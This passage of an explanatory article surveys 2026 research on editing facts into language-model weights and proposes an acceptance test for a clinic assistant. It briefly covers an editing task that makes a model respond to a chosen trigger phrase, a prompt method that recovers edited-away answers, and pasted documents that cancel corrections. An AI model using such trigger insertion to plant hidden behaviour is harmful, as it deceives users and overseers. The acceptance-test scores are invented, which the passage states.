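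In the third column, the editor saw the task statement and all the test inputs, and it got all of them right. For arithmetic, it wrote the rule into the weights, so the model could also handle new numbers. For opposites, capitals and translation, it stored the answers one by one, and the model failed on almost all other inputs. The results in the third column come from one run per task, and those in the last column come from two runs in total.

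Some of these edits severely damaged the model. Its perplexity was 17.3 before editing. When all the test inputs were available, the doubling edit raised it to 33.9 and the adding edit raised it to 752,686, which means the model could no longer predict ordinary text. The other four edits left it at 18.0 or below. With only 16 inputs, average perplexity stayed between 17.4 and 22.9 for every task. When Argon had examples with answers, its edits lowered the model's accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 13 percentage points, even though perplexity usually stayed the same.

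The edits also depended on the exact prompt format. When the researchers rephrased the prompts as questions, accuracy after edits by Claude Fable 5.1 fell to 13%. The unedited model with examples in its prompt still scored 89%. Telling another editor, GPT-6 Astra, that the test would use four wordings raised its average across them from 32% to 78%, but it also made the edits larger and lowered accuracy on the original wording.

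### Were these facts or only rules?

In Skianis and Likas's experiments, the model already had most of the knowledge before editing. It got only 1.9% of the capitals right because it usually copied the input, but with 16 examples in its prompt, it got 97.0% right. The successful edits mainly taught it what to do with an input and did not add the capitals themselves.

Other experiments from the same month mostly repaired faults or added procedures. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra edit two models in 16 runs. One edit changed only 1,023 numbers and raised a small model's mathematics score from 8.35% to 37.80%. An edit for medical questions barely raised the same model's score, from 10.57% to 10.81%, and another lowered a larger model's score from 34.57% to 33.46%. GPT-6 Astra discarded both medical edits, and it kept the original weights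 in six of the 16 runs. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, the 27-billion-weight model improved its own accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems, largely by reducing how often it ran out of space before answering. A 9-billion-weight model that edited itself fell from 47.5% to zero.

New procedures can be added to a model with very little damage. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), an agent inserted components that switch on only for a particular type of prompt. With them, two small models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits without error in the test. For two combined sets of components, predictions on about a million tokens of unrelated text were identical to the original model's. But four of 45 individual components had side effects, and some lost accuracy when the wording changed. Multiplication also follows a rule that the agent can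 work out, unlike a drug guideline.

In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), language models were given the rules of an unpublished game and wrote neural networks that could play new levels. The paper's hypothesis is that the language model first solves the problem as a program and then expresses that program in weights, which may explain why rules suit this approach.

*How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (Moreira and Lumburovska, 2026) provides the best evidence that an editor can add facts. In one of its 152 tasks, editors had to teach a small model a set of fictional facts, and the model was then tested with direct questions and paraphrases. Six of the 11 editors closed more than half the gap between the unedited model and a perfect score, and the top three scored at least 95 out of 100. The model can't have known these facts before, so the editors did more than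 uncover existing knowledge. However, each editor had only one attempt, and the score for this task didn't count damage to the model's other abilities. The fictional facts also had no old answer to replace, unlike the leaflet's claim about A and B.

Another task in the benchmark resembles the clinic's problem more closely. The editor had to make a model predict a chosen word after a particular two-word phrase, but not after other phrases, without harming its predictions on ordinary text. The guideline similarly concerns drugs A and B together, not either alone. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.4 when the trigger was a single word but only 56.8 when it was a two-word phrase. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 46.9 on the phrases, and no other editor scored above 10. A drug warning that also depends on the patient's age would need a third condition.

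## Checking that a correction was learned and survives later corrections

Suppose the clinic has trained its assistant on the March 2026 guideline, and the assistant now says that patients over 65 must not take drugs A and B together. One right answer is weak evidence that the training worked, because an edited model can state a new fact and then deny it, or recite a rule but fail to apply it to a patient. The developers should test for these faults before patients encounter them, and again whenever a later correction changes the same weights.

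### An acceptance test for the clinic

An acceptance test is a fixed set of checks that a changed system must pass before anyone relies on it. The test below has eight parts, starting with the easiest. The developers write 32 questions for each part and ask them in fresh conversations, before and after the training. Researchers have used versions of most of the parts separately, but the sequence and the pass mark of 30 are proposals, and the scores are invented.

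| Part | Example | Right before (of 32) | Right after (of 32) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct question | "Can a patient of 70 take A and B together?" | 0 | 32 | Pass |
| 2. Paraphrase | "My mother is 81 and takes A. Is it all right to add B?" | 0 | 31 | Pass |
| 3. Old answer or new | "For a patient of 70, are A and B safe together, or must she not combine them?" | 2 | 19 | Fail |
| 4. Multi-step inference | "A patient born in 1950 takes A. Which of B, C and D can the doctor add?" | 1 | 14 | Fail |
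| 5. Exceptions | "Does the guideline forbid A and B for a patient of 40?" | 3 | 30 | Pass |
| 6. Unrelated knowledge | Questions about other drugs, including some with similar names | 30 | 30 | Pass |
| 7. Contrary evidence | The direct question, with the old leaflet in the prompt | 0 | 9 | Fail |
| 8. Reversal | Remove the correction from a copy, then ask about 32 earlier corrections | 31 | 31 | Pass |

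Developers who stopped after part 2 would have released this assistant. It recites the rule perfectly, but it often goes back to the leaflet's answer when a question mentions that answer, and often fails to apply the rule when it has to work out the patient's age. The developers could add training examples of both kinds and keep the guideline in the document index. They would then have to start again from part 1, because the new training could undo something that had passed.

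Part 7 also needs some questions where the document *should* change the answer, such as one with a newer guideline that lifts the ban. Otherwise a model that ignored every document would pass.

If the questions are independent, a model that answers all 32 correctly could still have an error rate of up to 9%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The developers would need about 300 correct answers in a row to lower that limit to 1%, and for a drug warning it is worth writing the extra questions.

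When people disputed a correction, the developers should also report results for each group of annotators. Suppose 40 doctors and 10 patients judge whether the assistant's answers are a suitable length, and 36 doctors and 4 patients approve. The overall approval rate is 80%, but most patients disapprove. Averages can also mislead on uncertain facts. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking people how likely it is that a newly discovered vertebrate is venomous. If their estimates form two clusters, one low and one high, the average represents neither.

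### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

Part 3 follows a method from Gu, Huang and colleagues' *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (April 2026). They edited 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then gave the model multiple-choice questions whose options included both its original answer and the new one. For example, the model had originally named "Aubert" as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the new answer was John Russell Hind.

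They compared three editors: AlphaEdit, RLEdit (which treats a series of edits as a reinforcement learning problem) and UltraEdit (which calculates edits without a training stage). The table shows three standard scores alongside the multiple-choice result. For the first column, the tester gives the model the correct preceding words of the answer at each step, which makes the task much easier.

| Editor | Exact answer, with help (%) | Exact answer, without help (%) | Right according to a language model judge (%) | Chooses the new answer (%) |
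|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 37.3 |

The unedited model already chose the new answer a third of the time, perhaps because the new answers were true and it recognised some of them. UltraEdit raised that share by less than 4 percentage points, although it raised the share of exact answers given without help by 40 points. When the options included "I am uncertain", the models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit chose the new answer less often than the unedited model did, and chose "uncertain" much more often.

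Gu and colleagues use the term "surface compliance" for this gap, where a model produces the new answer when asked but doesn't select it when the old one is also on offer. Checking the model's probabilities would not have exposed the problem, because after RLEdit the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as likely as the old one in response to the direct question.

The researchers conclude that such edits make a model imitate the target answer without replacing the old memory. Their test can't quite establish that, because picking a letter is a different task from writing an answer, and editing may have made the models worse at it. Asking the edited models multiple-choice questions about unedited facts would help show whether it did. The order of the options made little difference, but the researchers report checking this only for the unedited model.

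Other evidence suggests that old answers remain in the weights. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes a method that works through the prompt, without changing the edited weights. Across three models and five editing techniques, it recovered the original answer for 80% of the edited facts tested. The clinic should therefore assume that its assistant can still produce the leaflet's claim, even after passing part 3.

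### Using a new fact in a chain of reasoning

*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACK, a benchmark for what part 4 measures. It has 1,500 problems, split equally among questions based on Wikidata (Wikipedia's sister database), programming tasks and mathematics. One question asks where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. A model that still gives Rishi Sunak as prime minister will look up the wrong spouse.

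The researchers first split each problem into the facts it requires and ask the model about each fact ten times. The model counts as knowing a fact if its most common answer is right. They then give the model the facts it lacks and test whether it can solve the whole problem. To pass, the model must give the right final answer and include every required fact in its written reasoning.

| Model and task | No new facts (%) | Facts in the prompt (%) | Fine-tuning on the facts (%) | External memory (%) |
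|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, Wikidata | 10.3 | 77.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen-3 8B, programming | 27.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B, mathematics | 68.8 | 70.7 | 68.7 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.2 11B, Wikidata | 12.5 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Wikidata | 22.9 | 70.8 | – | – |

Fine-tuning on the missing facts made almost no difference to these models. Putting the facts in the prompt helped two of them greatly on Wikidata questions, but had no measurable effect on Llama. These are small or older models, and the CODE method trained models of similar size to answer most of its multi-step questions, so a better training method may help more. But a good score on direct questions doesn't show that a model will use the fact elsewhere.

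Extra facts in the prompt can also make a model do worse. Qwen-3 1.7B passed 83.6% of the Wikidata questions when the prompt contained only the missing facts for the question being asked, but 22.2% when it contained the missing facts for all 500 questions. GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. A clinic that pastes every correction into the assistant's standing instructions should therefore repeat the test as the list grows.

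Feng and colleagues checked the reasoning as well as the answer, which matters because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Without new facts, Llama-3.2 11B got 32.6% of the final answers right on Wikidata but passed only 12.5% of the questions when its reasoning was also checked. Some of the other correct answers were coincidences, as when the model named the birthplace of a former president's spouse and the current president's spouse was born in the same place. Similarly, the clinic's assistant might advise a 76-year-old against adding B because of an unrelated warning about alcohol. That answer would look correct, but the assistant could still approve the combination for a patient who doesn't drink.

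The opposite failure occurred in programming. The model o4-mini used all the required facts in 77.0% of its attempts, but only 40.6% of them also produced a working program. More training on the facts would not fix this error.

### Weighing documents after a thousand edits

An assistant that can search documents has to decide when to trust a document over its own memory. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (September 2026) examined whether editing some facts in a model changes how it makes that decision about *other* facts.

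The main experiment made 1,000 edits in sequence to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested it on 174 facts about subjects that none of the edits had touched. For each question q and passage c, Anand calculated

M = log P(alternative answer | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c).

A positive M means the model favours the alternative. There were four kinds of passage: one matched the model's memory, one presented the alternative as a genuine update, one stated it as a plain falsehood, and one backed the falsehood with an unsupported claim of authority.

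A model that judges evidence well should be right most often when it is most confident, which is when M is far from zero. Anand ranked the decisions by confidence and calculated the error rate for the most confident ones, then for larger and larger shares. The area under the curve of error rate against share summarises the result. A rise in this area means that confidence has become a poorer guide to which decisions are right. Lowering the model's confidence equally on every decision would not change the area, because the ranking would stay the same.

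| Change to the model | General knowledge, MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Rise in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random noise, same size as the edits | 62.50 | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 edits with cautious LoRA | 62.75 | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 edits with MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| Most severe random noise | 37.25 | 26.0 | 0.088 |

The edits with cautious LoRA (low-rank adaptation with conservative settings) did not change the MMLU score, but they increased the area about 20 times as much as random noise of the same size did. Among the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Noise strong enough to ruin the model's general knowledge harmed its judgement of evidence slightly less than the LoRA edits did. Ordinary damage to the model is therefore unlikely to explain this harm, although the rise in perplexity shows that the LoRA edits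 had other side effects.

LoRA and MEMIT caused similar harm in different ways. LoRA made the model more likely to keep its remembered answers when a document contradicted them, while MEMIT made it more likely to accept whatever a document said. Averaging the two effects would suggest little change, which is another reason to include both misleading and reliable documents in part 7.

One of Anand's controls was less successful. It repeated the editing procedure with the answers shuffled among the facts, so the model learned nonsense. With a more aggressive LoRA setting at 100 edits, the shuffled version produced the same narrowing of M as the real edits, and Anand set that result aside as an effect of fine-tuning itself. At 1,000 edits, the shuffled control damaged the model so badly that it was no longer informative. Part of the harm may still come from a thousand rounds of training, whatever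 the content.

A retrieval test suggests that the harm matters in practice. For each question, the model received a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Its accuracy was 59.2% before editing, 47.1% after LoRA and 45.4% after MEMIT. Most real searches won't return documents this misleading, but the clinic's index may well contain both the guideline and the leaflet.

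Gu and colleagues found that text in the prompt can also override an edited fact. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the new answer 79.4% of the time when it had no document to read, but only 5.9% of the time when the prompt contained text supporting the old answer. That is lower than the unedited model's 14.0%. A patient who pastes in the old leaflet could therefore cancel the correction.

Anand also reports that three of five combinations of model and editor fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits. All three still gave every edited answer correctly, and the usual check on neighbouring facts looked normal. Part 6 should therefore include a broad test of ability as well as questions about similar drugs.

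### Contradictory edits to the same fact

The clinic's reviewers may keep arguing after the assistant has changed. Someone who trusts the leaflet could get the rule reversed, and the pharmacist could then get it restored. Gu and colleagues tested a similar sequence by editing 1,000 facts to new answers, then to false alternatives, then back to the first new answers. The table shows how often the model chose the answer taught in the latest round.

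| Editor | First edit (%) | Changed to a false answer (%) | First edit restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

None of the editors returned to its first-round result, and RLEdit ended below the unedited model's 33.7%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to residues that conflicting edits leave in the weights. But each model had been edited 3,000 times by the end, and editing can gradually damage a model even when the edits don't conflict. A comparison run with 1,000 unrelated edits in the middle round would show how much of the loss comes from the contradiction.

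In *FABLE*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried teaching a model two conflicting descriptions of the same subject together. FABLE is a method for editing whole passages into a model. It first uses question-answer pairs to train separate facts into earlier layers, then adjusts a later layer so that the model can reproduce the full text. The researchers wrote 100 test items, each with two such descriptions, and used them to edit Llama3-8B-Instruct.

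| Measure | Ordinary edits | Conflicting descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the full target text (ROUGE-L) | 97.8 | 93.0 |
| Key phrases present in answers to detailed questions (%) | 53.3 | 49.6 |
| Words of the expected detailed answer recovered in order (%) | 61.8 | 56.4 |

The scores fell only slightly, which the researchers see as a preliminary sign of robustness. The test covers one model and no rival method, and the two columns come from different sets of items. More importantly, its measures reward reproducing text, so a clinic assistant that recited the leaflet to one patient and the guideline to the next might score well, though it would be dangerous. The clinic needs to know which description the assistant uses for a patient of 70, and whether it can explain why the two differ. FABLE's experiments also made one edit at a time, so they don't show what happens when the second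 description is added months after the first.

### Why the latest correction should not win by default

If developers train on corrections as they arrive, the most recent one usually has the most influence. That works when a user has changed their mind, but it is a poor way to settle a disagreement between people, because the order may depend only on when each person was available.

Hase and colleagues point out that a typical edit request contains only a prompt and an answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", even though researchers often describe editing as belief revision. The request has no source, evidence or surrounding conversation, all of which a person would want before deciding whether to accept the claim, reject it or ask what the speaker meant. Benchmarks include no standard for when a model should resist a request, so a model that accepts every falsehood can get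 full marks.

The right response also depends on what the model already believes. Two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if their background beliefs differ. Some new facts also leave several possibilities open. If a reliable source said that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else, and the edit request wouldn't determine which.

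Another objection is that a few training steps that make "Cowboy Carter" more likely after "Beyoncé's latest album is" closely resemble ordinary next-word prediction. Nothing in the model's earlier training required it to revise its beliefs as the world changed, so it may never have learned how. Hase and colleagues acknowledge some evidence against this objection, which is that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones during fine-tuning.

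Researchers trained a small language model with 83 million weights on statements about an artificial world where some facts made others more likely, such as a person's education affecting their probable occupation. As an ideal for comparison, they built a statistical model that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule. After an edit, the language model gave the new fact correctly 100% of the time. But when the edit should have changed the answer to a related question, the model answered that question correctly only 1% of the time. For instance, after an edit changed someone's university, the model still gave their old occupation. A larger model or a better editing method might do better, but asking only about the edited fact would not have revealed this failure.

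The Bayesian model also shows what a principled treatment of order looks like. It counts the evidence for each answer, adds 1 to every count and divides by the total:

P(answer) = (1 + evidence for that answer) / (number of possible answers + all the evidence).

Suppose the clinic gives the leaflet a weight of 2 in favour of "safe" for a patient of 70, and the guideline a weight of 20 in favour of "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe" is then (1 + 20)/(2 + 22) = 87.5%. The order in which the documents arrive doesn't matter, because the weights add up to the same total either way.

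Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% probability of "unsafe", and each round of training moves it 90% of the way towards what that round teaches. If the leaflet comes first, the probability falls to 5% and then rises to 90.5%. If the guideline comes first, it rises to 95% and then falls to 9.5%. The order of training therefore reverses the assistant's advice, even though the evidence is the same.

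Counting evidence doesn't determine how much weight each source deserves. A source's age still matters, since a 2026 guideline may replace a 2020 one, but age should be measured from when the source was published, not from when a reviewer mentioned it.

The order of edits affects more than the disputed fact. Anand repeated the cautious LoRA edits on a second model, Mistral-7B, changing only the order of the same 1,000 edits between runs. The harm to the model's judgement of evidence ranged from 0.047 to 0.149.

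Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MuEdit*, studied edits in five areas, including factual knowledge, safety and sentiment classification. They found that later edits in one area often erased earlier ones in another, even with AlphaEdit. Their remedy is to choose an order that reduces interference. AlphaEdit needs directions that the protected knowledge leaves free, and two areas may have few of these in common. For a single layer, the researchers measure the conflict as

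C = 1 − (free directions the two areas share) / (free directions in the area with fewer).

If one area leaves 100 directions free, another leaves 60, and they share 45, then C = 1 − 45/60 = 0.25. The method averages C over the edited layers to score each pair of areas, then places areas with low scores next to each other. When a new area is added, the method finds the position where it conflicts least with its neighbours and protects the two areas just before it.

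This could help the clinic train corrections about drugs and corrections about tone without losing either. The developers have to settle the dispute about A and B first, because C measures interference between sets of weights, not which correction is true.

### Undoing a correction

Suppose regulators withdraw the guideline in 2027. The clinic could overwrite the rule with another edit or restore a saved copy of the assistant.

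In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to reverse selected edits to a model when developers no longer have its original weights. They made 100 edits and then tried to reverse 50 of them. One method used AlphaEdit to overwrite the selected facts. The other looked for the parts of the edited weights that carried those facts and shrank them. Both methods aimed to restore the original model's answers, which the researchers estimated by removing the strongest patterns from the edited weights.

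The table gives results for LLaMA3-8B on two datasets. "Kept" is how often the model's next token on the other 50 facts still matched the edited model's. "Restored" is how often its next token on the reversed facts matched the original model's.

| Dataset and original editor | Kept, overwriting (%) | Kept, targeted removal (%) | Restored, overwriting (%) | Restored, targeted removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
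| CounterFact, ROME | 91 | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| CounterFact, MEMIT | 77 | 55 | 59 | 59 |
| ZsRE, ROME | 86 | 87 | 61 | 73 |
| ZsRE, MEMIT | 47 | 49 | 38 | 47 |

Neither method is reliable enough for medical advice. Overwriting kept more of the other edits on CounterFact, while targeted removal did better on ZsRE, and with some other models the gap on ZsRE was wide. Both did worse when the original edits were spread over several layers, as they are with MEMIT. Reversing one fact at a time usually did less damage, but the clinic would still have to test every other correction afterwards.

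The developers avoid the problem by keeping an untouched copy of the original weights and a list of settled corrections, each with its source, date and limits. To withdraw a correction, they delete it from the list and train a fresh copy of the original weights on the rest. This restores the starting point exactly, and because the remaining corrections are mixed together in training, none overrides the others merely by coming last.

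The disadvantage is that rebuilding takes time and computing power. At the speed of CODE's batch edits, 1,000 corrections would take about 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. A larger assistant would need far more computing power, and the clinic has to repeat the acceptance test on every rebuilt version. The clinic could therefore rebuild once a month and handle urgent changes through its document index. On the day the regulators withdrew the guideline, the clinic would replace the document and add a notice to the assistant's standing instructions. It would also have to check that the assistant followed the notice, because the assistant's weights would contain the old rule until the next rebuild.
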